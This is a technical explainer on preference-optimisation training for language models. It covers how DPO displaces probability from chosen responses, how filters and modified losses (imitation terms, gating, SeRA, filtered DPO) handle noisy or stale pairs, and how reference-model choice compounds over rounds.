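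The KL penalty in the objective behind DPO doesn't prevent A and D from both losing probability. Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026) show in *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* that exactly the same loss follows from a weaker objective, which penalises changes only in the responses that occur in the dataset. If t is a response's probability divided by its reference probability, each response adds t·log t to the penalty, weighted by its reference probability. This term is smallest at t = 1/e, or about 0.37. If the penalty covers every possible response, they can't all shrink to 37%, because probabilities sum to one, but if it covers only A and D, both can shrink while other responses gain probability. If some response outside the data has at least as high a reward, the best solution of the weaker objective cuts both to 37% of their reference probability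 or less. The theorem doesn't show that training will find such a solution, only that the DPO loss doesn't exclude it.

### Pushing down an unlikely token

A language model assigns every possible next token a number called a logit. Softmax converts the logits to probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. A gradient step of size η against a token with probability p lowers that token's logit by η·(1 − p). It also raises every other token's logit by η times that token's own probability, so the most likely of the other tokens gets the largest increase.

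Suppose the correct next token in a solution is "8", the model's favourite is the plausible mistake "6", and "@" would be gibberish. With η = 2, one step against "6" or against "@" has these effects:

| Token | Before | After a step against "6" | After a step against "@" |
|---|---|---|---|
| "6" | 0.700 | 0.478 | 0.871 |
| "8" (correct) | 0.200 | 0.371 | 0.092 |
| "9" | 0.099 | 0.150 | 0.037 |
| "@" | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.000 |

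Pushing down the plausible mistake nearly doubles the correct token's probability, but pushing down "@" more than halves it, even though "@" started at only 0.1%. Nearly all the probability that "6" gains comes from "8" and "9". Researchers call this the *squeezing effect*.

The push is also stronger for unlikely tokens. If each token of a chosen answer has a probability of 0.8, the factor 1 − p is 0.2. For a rejected token with a probability of 0.01, it is 0.99, about five times as large. Imitation training therefore slows down as it succeeds, while training against a response speeds up until the factor is close to 1. Training acts on the logits, through the network's weights, and there the factor can't exceed 1. Cho and colleagues describe a gradient that grows without limit as the rejected probability approaches zero, but that is the gradient with respect to the probability itself.

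DPO's weight on each pair starts at one half, even when the model already gives the rejected response a very low probability. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), which studies models that handle images and text, calls such responses easy negatives and traces the squeezing effect to them. The weight shrinks as the gap widens, which should limit the damage, but according to the paper's analysis it often fails to suppress the easy negatives' part of the gradient.

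The table shows a push against one token without a matching push in favour of another. Where the chosen and rejected answers first differ, the preceding text is still the same, so both pushes act on the same logits. The chosen token's logit rises, the rejected token's falls, and the others don't change because the side effects cancel. After that point the preceding texts differ, and each later position in the rejected answer gets only the downward push. These changes affect the chosen answer through the shared weights.

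In *Gradient-Gated DPO*, Mouiche and Bahi (2026) trained Pythia-410M, a small open model, on human-labelled assistant dialogues and measured how the log-probabilities of different responses changed. Chosen responses fell by 11.9 on average, which makes them roughly 150,000 times less likely. Rejected responses fell by 26.4 and unrelated ones by 27.6, while the model's own most probable output rose by 5.9. The freed probability therefore went to responses outside the pair that the model already favoured.

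The effect isn't universal. In the same study, chosen responses lost only 0.06 units on LLaMA-7B with the same dataset, and they gained 1.1 on another dataset. The study also used fixed datasets, so the rejected responses were not sampled from the model. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) argues that sampling from the current model weakens squeezing, because the rejected responses then tend to have high probability under the model. This would partly protect iterative DPO.

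To get part of that protection with a fixed dataset, the same work proposes training the model to imitate both the chosen and the rejected responses before DPO starts, which makes the rejected responses more likely at the outset. Other responses then lost probability more slowly. When Mouiche and Bahi tried this on Pythia-410M, the drop in probability for unrelated responses shrank from 27.6 to 20.3 units, but the chosen responses lost as much as before.

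### "No" over "Never"

Very similar answers cause displacement in another way. Razin and colleagues showed this in training runs that each used one prompt, asking whether the model agrees with a statement, and two one-token answers. When Llama-3-8B was trained to prefer "Yes" over "No", the probability of "Yes" dropped at its lowest from 0.99 to 0.03, but the tokens that gained probability were variants such as a lower-case "yes". When the smaller model OLMo-1B was trained to prefer "No" over "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01, and "Yes" was among the tokens that gained most. These figures are averages over ten runs, each with a different prompt.

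The cause lies in how a network computes logits. It represents the text so far as a hidden vector and each token as another vector, and the token's logit is the inner product of the two. Training on "No over Never" moves the hidden vector in the direction of No's vector minus Never's. Here is an invented case with two dimensions, where the first number is negative for denial and positive for agreement. The direction of movement is (−2, 1) − (−3, 0) = (1, 1):

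| Token | Vector | Change in logit |
|---|---|---|
| No | (−2, 1) | −1 |
| Never | (−3, 0) | −3 |
| Yes | (2, 1) | +3 |

"No" gains two points on "Never", which lowers the loss. But moving away from the stronger denial also means moving towards agreement, so "Yes" gains the most. If the pair had been "No" over "Yes", the direction would have been (−4, 0), and the logit of "No" would have risen by 8.

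For longer answers, the researchers derived a score called centred hidden embedding similarity, or CHES. Add up the hidden vectors at every token of the chosen response to get s₊, and do the same for the rejected response to get s₋. Then

CHES = s₊ · s₋ − ‖s₊‖²

and a higher score predicts more displacement. If s₊ is (10, 0), a rejected response with the sum (0, 10) gives −100, while one with the sum (20, 0) gives +100. Long rejected responses tend to have high scores, because the inner products between hidden vectors are almost always positive (over 99% of them for Llama-3-8B on UltraFeedback).

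To test the score, they sorted the UltraFeedback pairs by CHES, took 512 pairs at each of five points from lowest to highest, and trained a model on each set. The higher a set's CHES, the more the log-probability of the chosen responses fell, though in the lowest-scoring sets it rose. Edit distance, which counts the changes needed to turn one text into another, didn't predict the fall. A filter that only removes pairs with nearly the same wording would therefore miss many of the harmful ones.

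### When training to refuse reduces refusals

In a second experiment, Razin and colleagues used ordinary DPO and a reward filter to try to make two chat models refuse unsafe requests more often. Each model wrote two answers to every request, and a judge model labelled each answer as a refusal or not. If only one answer was a refusal, it became the preferred answer. If both were refusals or neither was, a reward model picked the better one.

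Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-2B-IT already refused most of the training requests, so both answers were refusals in over 70% of the pairs. After DPO, the refusal rate on these requests fell from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama and from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma. Training only on pairs of two refusals also caused the drop, as did training only on pairs of two non-refusals. Choosing the preferred answer at random instead of with the reward model gave similar results, so wrong reward scores were not the main cause.

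They then trained on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest CHES, adjusted for length, and refusals went up instead of down. They didn't compare this with training on a random 5% of the pairs, but although less training could explain a smaller drop, it can't easily explain a rise. Keeping 15% of the pairs still worked, but the refusal rate dropped again when they kept more. Adding an imitation term to the loss while keeping all the pairs also prevented the drop, but raised refusals less than the filter did.

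### Which poor pairs a filter removes and which it creates

These mechanisms point to three kinds of dangerous pair. Common filters treat them differently:

| Poor pair | Highest score over lowest | Any correct answer over any wrong one |
|---|---|---|
| Gibberish as the rejected response | selects it whenever the group contains one | includes it in some pairs (3 of the 15 in the example) |
| Two answers of nearly the same kind | creates it when all the answers are alike | excludes two correct or two wrong answers, but allows solutions that differ in one number |
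| Weak chosen response | avoids it if the group contains a better one | uses a lucky guess as readily as a sound solution |

The highest-over-lowest rule causes the gibberish problem because picking the lowest-scoring answer selects outliers. This may be why Xiao and colleagues got better results by avoiding the worst answer. Sampling at a high temperature makes the problem worse. In the four-token example, a temperature of 1.3 would raise the chance of drawing "@" from 0.1% to 0.4%. If every position in a 200-token answer were like this, the share of answers with at least one such token would rise from 18% to 55%.

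A response with a low reward score can still have a high probability. For example, a short, fluent, useless answer can score badly even if the model writes it often, and pushing it down is harmless or helpful, like pushing down "6" in the table. A filter meant to prevent squeezing should therefore check the rejected response's average token probability, which the training script already calculates.

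Similar pairs arise because a rule that takes the highest and lowest scores always selects a pair, even when a group contains eight versions of the same answer. Requiring the two answers to have different labels, such as one refusal and one non-refusal, removes the worst cases without the need to compute CHES. In the data of Razin and colleagues, pairs with one answer of each kind tended to have lower CHES scores than pairs with two answers of the same kind. A minimum gap in reward helps less reliably, because a reward model can give quite different scores to two refusals.

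Weak chosen responses harm the model even without displacement, because training directly raises their probability. Pan and colleagues found this with pairs that were correctly ordered but poor in quality. If all the answers to a prompt are bad, a rule that compares answers only within that prompt still keeps the highest-scoring one. Mislabelled pairs, where the chosen response is the worse one, are a separate problem.

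Even a perfect filter is limited because it acts before the update. The rejected answer D is plausible when the filter selects it, but after losing 15 or 30 units of log-probability it is as unlikely as gibberish, and the optimiser may still be pushing it down. Sampling new pairs more often helps, as does changing the loss.

### The imitation term, for and against

The most common change to the loss adds ordinary imitation training on the chosen response. In the version that Pang and colleagues used, the loss is

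DPO loss − α · log π(chosen) / (number of tokens in the chosen response)

with α = 1. They compared it with plain DPO after one round, using the same pairs on GSM8K. On ARC-Challenge, a multiple-choice science test, and on the MATH competition problems, they made the same comparison:

| Test | Before training | Plain DPO | DPO with imitation term |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 55.6% | 61.8% | 73.1% |
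| ARC-Challenge | 77.8% | 82.8% | 84.8% |
| MATH | 12.5% | 12.4% | 17.7% |

The 11.3-point gain on GSM8K is far too large to be chance. Preventing displacement is a natural explanation, since the chosen solutions lost probability there under plain DPO. On the other two tests, their log-probability barely rose under plain DPO and didn't clearly fall. The term still added 5.3 points on MATH, so it must do more than stop a fall.

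Cho and colleagues warn that the term can dominate training. With β = 0.1 and α = 1, they calculate that it pushes the chosen response up at least ten times as hard as DPO does, but their formula doesn't divide the term by the number of tokens. With that division, the term's coefficient for a 200-token solution is 0.005, while DPO's is 0.05 at the first step, so the term starts out a tenth as strong. The two coefficients are equal when the margin reaches about 2.9. In the runs by Pang and colleagues, the term therefore mattered mainly for pairs that DPO had already separated, where DPO's push had faded.

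The counter-evidence comes from Xiong, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Building Math Agents with Multi-Turn Iterative Preference Learning*. They trained models that solve maths problems over several turns by writing Python code and reading its output. Their loss was a DPO variant that ignores the tokens that the code interpreter returns, and each pair consisted of a random correct attempt and a random wrong one. They added the imitation term to training from two versions of Gemma-1.1-it-7B:

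| Starting model | Rounds | Test | Before DPO | DPO | DPO with imitation term |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned for 3 epochs | 3 | GSM8K | 77.5% | 83.9% | 81.7% |
| | | MATH | 46.1% | 51.2% | 49.5% |
| Fine-tuned for 100 steps | 1 | GSM8K | 50.8% | 57.8% | 61.0% |
| | | MATH | 23.7% | 27.9% | 30.1% |

The term hurt the model that had already learned the task from up to 510,000 worked solutions, and helped the one that had barely learned the format. Xiong and colleagues conclude that it helps when the starting model is badly underfitted. That would also explain Pang and colleagues' result, because they started from a general chat model with no training on the task. Another of Pang and colleagues' runs fits this explanation less well. It began with imitation training on the correct solutions, yet plain DPO reached only 60.3% on GSM8K, against 73.1% with the term. But those solutions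 came from the model itself, and imitating them had raised its accuracy only to 65.2%, so it may still have been underfitted.

The researchers blame the harm to the well-trained model on a collapse of its distribution, meaning that it concentrates on too few solutions. As evidence, they report that in the third round chosen responses averaged a log-probability of −126 with the term and −166 without it, while rejected ones averaged −222 and −350. The best model with the term also came from the second round, not the third. This fits a collapse, but the term is meant to raise the probability of chosen responses, and higher values alone don't show that the samples became less varied.

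The two comparisons also differ in the number of rounds. A term that concentrates the model on its current solutions could help in one round but hurt by the third, when the model has to generate varied samples for training. Testing the well-trained model after one round would distinguish between the two explanations. Judging by the size of the test sets, the losses of 2.2 and 1.7 points are also each less than twice their standard error, so the harm is less certain than the gain on GSM8K.

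The learning rate also matters. The maths agents' reasoning collapsed after a few steps of plain DPO at 10⁻⁶, but improved at 2 × 10⁻⁷ or 4 × 10⁻⁷ with samples from the current model. Pang and colleagues used 7 × 10⁻⁷, so the term may have partly compensated for a step size too large for plain DPO. Fresh samples may also make the term unnecessary, as in the runs by Lanchantin and colleagues.

### Limiting the push on the rejected response

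Other losses act on the rejected side. Mouiche and Bahi multiply the rejected response's part of the loss by a gate

g = σ( 50 · (s − 0.10) )

where s is the geometric mean of its token probabilities under the current model. At s = 0.2 the gate is 0.99 and the loss is almost ordinary DPO. At 0.10 it is 0.5, and at 0.05 it is 0.08.

The gate weakens the downward push on the rejected response, but it can also strengthen the upward push on the chosen one. Suppose β is 0.1, the chosen response hasn't moved, the rejected one has lost 30 units, and s is 0.05. Plain DPO has a margin of 3, and both responses get a push of 0.047 (leaving out the factor β). With the gate, the margin is only 0.23. The push on the chosen response rises to 0.44, nine times as strong, while the push on the rejected one falls only to 0.034. In this example, the gate mainly keeps raising the chosen response after plain DPO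 would have almost stopped.

On Pythia-410M, with the same dialogue data for every loss, the average changes in log-probability were:

| Loss | Chosen responses | Unrelated responses | Gap between chosen and rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | −11.90 | −27.55 | 14.45 |
| IPO | −0.95 | −7.82 | 8.48 |
| Cal-DPO | +1.03 | −3.02 | 7.77 |
| Gated DPO | +1.17 | −1.42 | 8.48 |

IPO replaces the DPO loss with a squared error around a target gap between the chosen and rejected responses, so widening the gap past the target no longer lowers the loss. Cal-DPO ties each response's implicit reward to a fixed value. Either change removes most of the displacement without a gate, which suggests that the unlimited gap is a large part of the problem. Gated DPO raised the likelihood of the chosen responses for all four models on both datasets.

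It is much less clear whether the answers improved. Two judge models compared outputs on 30 prompts, and the gated versions won between 52.0% and 68.7% of the time across 32 comparisons. With 30 prompts, the standard error of each win rate is about nine points. The comparisons all use the same prompts, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent comparisons would be.

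Cho and colleagues set a firmer limit by replacing the rejected response's probability in the loss with a mixture of its current and reference probabilities. With equal parts of each, driving the rejected response's probability to zero widens the gap by only 0.69, and any further improvement has to come from the chosen response. For a single pair, they prove that the chosen response's probability can't fall below half its reference value as long as the loss decreases at every step. *PrefPI* (2026) reports that a DPO baseline in iterative training was unstable until the researchers bounded the push on rejected samples.

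Pipano and colleagues change the penalty instead, so that it is smallest when a response keeps its reference probability. Their loss, SquaredPO, gives each response its own β, which grows as the response becomes less likely. If a response falls to a tenth of its reference probability, its β is ten times larger. In their experiments with Llama-3-8B-Instruct on summaries of Reddit posts, SquaredPO reduced displacement and performed about as well as DPO.

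Removing the downward push altogether would go too far. *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (2025) finds that, late in training, this push affects how models behave outside the training distribution, and suggests that it may help DPO generalise better than imitation does.

### How much is the filter and how much is the loss

Pang et al. and Mouiche and Bahi changed only the loss and kept the pairs the same, so the 11.3-point difference on GSM8K and the shift in the chosen log-probability from −11.9 to +1.2 are effects of the loss, although a filter had already selected the GSM8K pairs. A bound on the push also stabilised the PrefPI baseline without better pairs.

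Ge and colleagues varied both the loss and the filter when training a shopping assistant. Adding the imitation term to the loss raised accuracy by 25.4 points, and a stricter filter raised it by 5.9. Training failed without the imitation term, while the stricter filter improved a procedure that already worked.

In the refusal experiment by Razin and colleagues, by contrast, the filter helped more than the imitation term. Most of the pairs contained two answers of the same kind, so the model could learn little from them about when to refuse. A better loss can stop such pairs from making harmful answers more probable, but it can't supply the missing contrast. The pairs in the maths experiments always had one correct and one wrong answer, so there was more to gain from changing the loss than from filtering.

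## Wrong scores, stale samples and repeated rounds

A pair of fluent, clearly different answers can still have its preferred and rejected labels swapped. One such pair does little harm, but errors add up over a run, and each round starts from a model trained on earlier errors.

### Flipped labels

Tu and colleagues tested the effect of label noise by swapping the better and worse answers in each pair with probability p, which they varied from 0 to 1. At p = 0.5 the labels are random, and at p = 1 they are all reversed. After one round of DPO on Qwen2.5-7B with the offset rule, small amounts of noise did little damage to accuracy on GSM8K and MATH-500, but accuracy dropped sharply when many labels were reversed.

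By their description, the flips are in the reward model's training data, which makes the tolerance less surprising. A reward model averages over many pairs. If 20% of labels flip at random, an answer preferred 90% of the time appears to be preferred 74% of the time, so it still ranks first. With enough data, the ranking stays the same for any rate of random flips below 50%.

DPO also has some protection against flipped pairs, at least early on. At the first step every pair has a weight of one half, so flipping a share ε of the labels multiplies the average gradient by 1 − 2ε. This factor is 0.6 for 20% noise and 0.2 for 40%, so the gradient is weaker but still points in the right direction. Later, the weighting favours flipped pairs. Once the model correctly separates pairs of a certain kind by a margin of 2, a correctly labelled pair of that kind has a weight of 0.12 and a flipped one 0.88,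 more than seven times as much. This is because the loss gives more weight to pairs that the model ranks opposite to their labels, whether the mistake is in the model or the label.

### Which pairs to remove

Jia, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Rollouts Are Worth Learning*, compared filters on data with known errors. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B with DPO on UltraFeedback pairs, after corrupting none, 20% or 40% of them. To corrupt a pair, they kept its prompt but took both responses from other prompts, using a rejected response as the chosen one and a chosen response as the rejected one. The worse response was therefore labelled as preferred, and neither response answered the prompt.

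They tested three kinds of filter:

- *Random removal* drops a fixed share of the pairs.
- *Margin removal* drops the pairs with the lowest implicit reward margin, β·Δ(chosen) − β·Δ(rejected). A negative margin means that training has so far moved the model against the label.
- *Gradient removal* computes each pair's gradient separately and compares it with the average gradient of the other pairs in the same update. If the inner product of the two is negative, the pair would undo part of what the others teach, and the filter drops it. The share it removes can change from one update to the next.

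The table gives the share of uncorrupted test pairs that the trained model ranks correctly by implicit reward. Guessing would give 50%.

| Filter | No corruption | 20% corrupted | 40% corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.9% | 50.1% | 43.0% |
| Random, 10% removed | 54.2% | 50.2% | 43.3% |
| Lowest margin, 10% removed | 56.5% | 54.4% | 48.6% |
| Gradient, average includes the pair itself | 56.2% | 52.4% | 44.1% |
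| Gradient, average of the other pairs only | 56.8% | 55.4% | 52.0% |

Random removal hardly helps because it leaves the share of bad pairs unchanged. Suppose 40 of 100 pairs are bad and a filter removes 25. A random filter leaves about 30 bad pairs out of 75, which is still 40%, while a perfect one leaves 15 out of 75, or 20%. Jia and colleagues also raised the removal rates to 20% and 40% on the most corrupted data. Random removal still didn't help, and margin removal did better than at lower rates but remained behind the gradient filter.

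The last two rows differ only in whether the average includes a pair's own gradient. Take an invented batch in which seven pairs have the gradient (1, 0) and an eighth, which opposes them, has (−1, 5). The average over all eight is (0.75, 0.625), and its inner product with the eighth gradient is about +2.4, so the filter keeps the eighth pair. If the average covers only the other seven, the inner product is −1 and the filter removes the pair. A pair with a large enough gradient can therefore shift the average enough to avoid removal, which Jia and colleagues call self-protection.

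Each result is an average over five runs. At 40% corruption, the better gradient filter beat margin removal by 3.4 points (p = 0.018). At lower corruption levels, the difference at the end of training could be due to chance, but the gradient filter was clearly ahead on average over the whole run.

A GRPO experiment in the same study shows that the wrong filter can make training less stable. Without a filter, a small Gemma model averaged 48.3% on GSM8K, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points across five runs. Dropping the roughly 5% of answers with the lowest rewards in their groups lowered the average to 45.2% and raised the standard deviation to 21 points. A gradient filter raised the average to 54.8% and kept the standard deviation at 0.8 points.

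The DPO gains barely appeared in the text the models wrote. On IFBench, a test of following precise instructions, models trained on the most corrupted data scored 12.5% without a filter and 12.3% with the better gradient filter. Corruption made little difference there either, since the unfiltered model scored 12.8% after training on clean data. On the part of RewardBench 2 where the model ranks answers by how well they follow instructions, the filter lowered the score from 56.4% to 45.6%. Finding the bad pairs therefore didn't produce a better assistant in this experiment, perhaps because training changed the model too little for these tests to detect.

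The gradient filter also relies on most pairs in a batch being sound. This is reasonable when errors are accidental, but if most labels have the same fault, the fault becomes part of the average, and the filter removes the pairs that contradict it.

### When all the errors point the same way

A bias towards longer responses is the best-known fault of this kind. Ko, Dingliwal and colleagues (2025), in *SeRA*, point out that preference datasets often have this bias and that GPT-4 has a similar one as a judge. Random errors partly cancel over many pairs, but a preference for length doesn't, and selecting the top answers in each round makes responses steadily longer even when the preference is moderate.

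Suppose a reward score is the answer's quality plus half its length, both measured in standard deviations and unrelated to each other. The score then has a correlation of 0.45 with length. The best of eight answers scores on average 1.42 standard deviations above the mean, so its length averages 0.64 standard deviations above the mean. If answers average 200 tokens with a standard deviation of 50, the selected ones average 232. A model that learns to imitate them starts the next round at an average of 232 tokens, and the same filter then selects answers averaging about 264. After four rounds the average is 327, although the reward model hasn't changed. DPO can increase length even faster, because it also trains the model away from the rejected responses, which are shorter than average by the same amount.

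The offset rule can correct a reward model where a verifier exposes its mistakes, but open-ended requests have no verifier. Ko and colleagues use the policy itself as the scorer. SeRA trains for three rounds:

1. Run ordinary DPO on the whole dataset.
2. Compute Δ(chosen) − Δ(rejected) for every original pair, and keep the 70% with the largest margins.
3. Sample several new answers to each prompt, and pair the one with the highest implicit reward with the one with the lowest. Keep enough of the widest pairs to bring the dataset back to its original size.
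4. Run DPO on the combined pairs, with the latest model as the reference. Then repeat steps 2 to 4.

In the final round, the implicit reward is a weighted average of the changes in log-probability over the last two rounds, with 70% of the weight on the more recent round. The averaging is meant to keep a single model's quirks from determining which pairs survive.

The table shows how often Claude 3, acting as judge, preferred the trained model's answers to those of the model before DPO, with each tie counted as half a win.

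| Model | Test | DPO | Iterative DPO | SeRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyLlama, 1.1B | AlpacaEval | 55.1% | 64.5% | 74.2% |
| | UltraFeedback | 59.8% | 64.4% | 73.1% |
| Pythia, 2.8B | AlpacaEval | 53.0% | 63.2% | 70.7% |
| | UltraFeedback | 57.5% | 65.9% | 71.7% |
| Mistral, 7B | AlpacaEval | 71.4% | 89.0% | 86.9% |
| | UltraFeedback | 65.6% | 81.8% | 84.4% |

SeRA was well ahead on the two small models. On Mistral-7B, it scored lower than iterative DPO on one test and higher on the other. A version with many more self-generated pairs, twice as many as the original dataset contained, reached 92.7% and 90.6% on Mistral, but it also trained on more data than iterative DPO.

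An experiment with TinyLlama on two other datasets measured the effects of steps 2 and 3 separately. On HH-RLHF, a collection of assistant dialogues, iterative DPO scored 63.0, SeRA's selection of old pairs alone scored 65.4, and the full method scored 66.1. On summaries of Reddit posts, the corresponding scores were 59.6, 61.0 and 62.7. Each step added between 0.7 and 2.4 points.

Ko and colleagues also randomly swapped 20% and 40% of the labels. SeRA beat the other methods on most tests, by a wider margin than on clean data. This fits Jia and colleagues' finding that removing low-margin pairs recovered several points.

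The evidence that filtering reduces length bias is less certain. Four ways of selecting pairs were compared on TinyLlama, and training on high-margin pairs gave the model whose implicit rewards correlated least with response length. Choosing pairs by GPT-4's scores did not reduce the correlation. Ko and colleagues argue that networks learn the real preference first and incidental features such as length later, so pairs that still have small margins mostly teach the incidental features. But length is a very simple feature, and a model may learn it early. If it does, pairs with a long chosen response get large margins, and the filter keeps them. Whether filtering removes or strengthens a bias therefore depends on how quickly the model learns that bias.

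The selection doesn't depend much on which model makes it. Any two of the three models overlapped by at least 83% in the pairs they kept, measured as the pairs both kept divided by the pairs either kept. Two random selections of 70% would overlap by 54%. But the models all learned from the same data, so their agreement could come from a shared bias as easily as from correct judgement.

Mixing old pairs with new ones that the model had scored itself worked better than using either alone, but TinyLlama's win rate dipped slightly when the new pairs outnumbered the original dataset three to one. Ko and colleagues suspect the cause was bias in the model's scores or a lack of variety in its answers.

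### Chosen responses that the model has overtaken

SeRA keeps most of the original pairs for all three rounds, but by the third round the model may write better answers than the chosen ones. Training on a pair still raises the probability of its chosen answer, even when the model can already write a better one. *Filtered Direct Preference Optimization* (Morimura, Sakamoto and colleagues, 2024) removes such pairs. Before each pass over the data, the current model writes one new answer to every prompt, and a reward model scores it against the chosen answer. If the new answer scores higher, the script deletes the pair. The new answer is not added to the training data.

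In the running example, suppose C is the chosen response in a pair and the current model writes E. The reward model gives E 1.0 and C 0.5, so the filter discards the pair, although C is correct and E is wrong. The filter is only as accurate as its reward model, but a mistake removes a pair and doesn't add a bad one.

The experiments used Pythia models of at most 2.8 billion parameters, so they are now of historical interest. In the most realistic one, a quarter of the responses came from the original HH datasets and the rest from the model before DPO. On requests for help, GPT-4o preferred the trained model to the starting model 54.3% of the time after DPO and 62.8% after filtered DPO. On prompts that test harmlessness, the figures were 89.1% and 94.4%. On another dataset, filtered DPO with half high-quality and half ordinary pairs matched plain DPO with only high-quality pairs, although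 filtered DPO could train for up to twice as many passes.

Deletion is permanent, so the rule becomes stricter with every pass. If a chosen response is better than 80% of what the model writes, it survives one comparison with a probability of 0.8, five with 0.33 and ten with 0.11, even if the model doesn't improve. Morimura and colleagues tried a looser rule, which deletes a pair only if the new answer wins by a minimum margin, but larger margins generally gave worse results.

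### Age and measured deviation

Iterative DPO mostly avoids outdated chosen responses by generating new ones each round, but these also become stale as the policy is updated within the round. A filter can limit staleness using either the number of updates since a response was generated or how much the policy has changed on that response. *RollVerify* (Yao, Tan and colleagues, 2026) compared these two measures in GRPO.

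Their samples were unusually mixed. A few very long answers can hold up a whole batch, so some training systems pause unfinished answers when a batch is full and let the updated model continue them later. A long answer can then contain passages by several successive models. Yao and colleagues measure its deviation as the average over its tokens of

| current probability / probability when sampled − 1 |

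A token whose probability has risen from 0.50 to 0.51 contributes 0.02. The table shows the cost of training a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and its accuracy afterwards on two sets of competition problems.

| Samples | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | GPU days |
|---|---|---|---|
| All from the current model | 29.4% | 27.4% | 30.1 |
| Paused and resumed, no filter | 19.5% | 19.1% | 19.4 |
| At most 3 updates old | 18.7% | 18.4% | 19.8 |
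| At most 1 update old | 21.2% | 20.9% | 26.6 |
| Deviation at most 0.02 | 21.1% | 20.3% | 27.1 |
| Deviation at most 0.01 | 27.7% | 24.2% | 29.0 |
| Deviation at most 0.005 | 29.9% | 26.4% | 33.3 |

Even with the age filter, the policy's entropy exploded (its choices became more and more scattered) and accuracy fell. Lanchantin and colleagues, by contrast, saw entropy fall on maths. Age is a crude measure because a single update may change one answer's probability a lot and another's hardly at all.

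But limiting deviation worked better than limiting age only when the deviation limit was stricter than 0.02. At 0.02, it did no better than an age limit of one update and used about the same compute. Age limits can't be tightened in the same way, because the only age below one update is zero. The strictest deviation limit discarded so many answers that training took more compute than using fresh samples throughout.

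RollVerify therefore repairs answers instead of discarding them. After each update, it cuts an unfinished answer at the first passage with an average deviation of 0.01 or more. It then cuts what remains at the first token with a deviation of 2 or more, and the current model continues from there. With an 8-billion-parameter model, RollVerify averaged 57.2% accuracy on four maths tests, while fresh samples gave 57.3% and paused answers continued without checks gave 45.9%. Three methods that kept the stale samples and changed the loss reached between 51.5% and 55.2%. RollVerify took 57.5 GPU days, and fresh samples took 98.1.

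Only tokens that are now at least three times as likely reach the token limit of 2. A token that has become less likely never has a deviation above 1, because a probability can't fall below zero. So a token that the current model would almost never write passes this check, though it still counts towards the passage's average.

These results may not fully apply to DPO. GRPO's gradient is accurate only for samples close to the current policy, whereas an old pair still gives DPO a valid comparison. This could be why the DPO runs by Lanchantin and colleagues didn't need fresh samples at every step. A deviation filter would also add almost no computation to DPO if the reference is the model that generated the round's samples, because the training script already computes the two probabilities the filter needs for every token.

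### Why the gains shrink

Even with new samples each round, improvement slows down, as it did in Pang and colleagues' four rounds on GSM8K, which ended at 81.6% accuracy. Rising accuracy leaves less to gain, but that explains only part of the slowdown, because the share of remaining errors removed also fell, from 39% in the first round to 18%, 14% and 3% in the next three. With 1,319 test problems, each score has a standard error of about 1.1 points, so the last gain of half a point could be due to chance.

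One cause is the filter itself, which drops more and more prompts as the model learns to solve them. With 30 answers per prompt, a problem the model solves 99% of the time has only a 26% chance of surviving the filter. The problems that remain are increasingly those the model rarely solves.

In Tu and colleagues' six-round run, performance nearly levelled off after three rounds of sampling at a temperature of 0.7. They then raised the temperature to 1.0 for two rounds and 1.2 for the last, which gave the verifier more varied answers to choose from and brought further gains.

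A reward model can also go out of date, because it learned from the answers of an earlier policy. In another experiment, Tu and colleagues had DeepSeek-V3 mark about 7,500 new answers in each round and retrained their process reward model on them. Over three rounds, the policy's average on four maths tests rose from 62.7% to 65.8%, and the reward model got better at finding wrong steps. Without a comparison run that keeps the old reward model, it is hard to say how much of the policy's gain came from retraining.

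### Chosen and rejected responses growing alike

When one model writes both responses in every pair, the rejected responses improve as the model does. If its responses also become more uniform, the gap between the chosen and rejected ones narrows. Suppose the reward scores of a group of eight responses have a standard deviation of 1 at the start and 0.5 a few rounds later. The expected gap between the highest and lowest score falls from 2.8 to 1.4. If the Bradley–Terry probabilities are right, the chance that the rejected response is actually the better one rises from 5% to 19%. The labels become noisier from round to round, even though the reward model is as accurate as before.

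*Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) identifies this narrowing as a weakness of self-rewarding training, where the model also judges its own answers. To remedy it, the method takes the rejected responses from the initial model, while the chosen ones draw on a model that has trained for one more round. With Llama-3.1-8B, this raised the win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 19.69% to 29.44%.

However, old rejected responses increase the risk of likelihood displacement, because the current model may hardly ever write them. Requiring a minimum score gap between paired current samples would avoid very similar pairs without reusing old responses, but it would leave fewer pairs in later rounds.

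### A fixed or a moving reference model

The choice of reference model determines how far repeated rounds can take the policy. Suppose the reward r stays the same and every round reaches the best policy for its KL-penalised objective. If the reference is always the initial model π₀, every round aims at the same target:

π ∝ π₀ · exp(r/β)

If the reference moves to the latest model after each round, the exponentials multiply, and after T rounds the policy is

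π ∝ π₀ · exp(T·r/β)

Four rounds at β = 0.1 are then equivalent to one round at β = 0.025. With a fixed reference, later rounds can only get closer to the original target.

This matters most when the scores have a consistent bias. Suppose that the longer of two equally good answers gets an extra 0.1 points. At β = 0.1, one round multiplies the odds of the model giving the longer answer rather than the shorter one by 2.7. After four rounds, the factor is still 2.7 if the reference is fixed, but 55 if it is updated each round. Real differences in quality grow in the same way, which is the reason to update the reference.

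Making the latest model the reference also resets the DPO weights, because every margin becomes zero and every weight returns to one half. SeRA depends on this reset because it keeps the pairs with the largest margins, which would contribute the least to the next update if the reference stayed fixed.

A fixed reference isn't always safer, so a team may prefer to update the reference after each round and limit the total change by raising β. Under the same idealised assumptions, four rounds at β = 0.4 end at the same policy as one round at β = 0.1.

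## What selection costs in diversity

Over several rounds, a model's answers tend to become more similar, which leaves the filter less variety to choose from. Selection causes part of this. Even if the filter keeps only correct answers, training on them can make other correct answers rarer.

### Correct answers that the sample misses

Suppose a model can solve a problem by two methods. It uses method a with probability 0.3 and method b with probability 0.1, and otherwise gets the problem wrong. In a group of eight answers, method a has a 94% chance of appearing at least once, but method b has only a 57% chance. If method b doesn't appear, the filter can't keep it, and training on method a alone usually lowers the probability of method b as well as that of the wrong answers.

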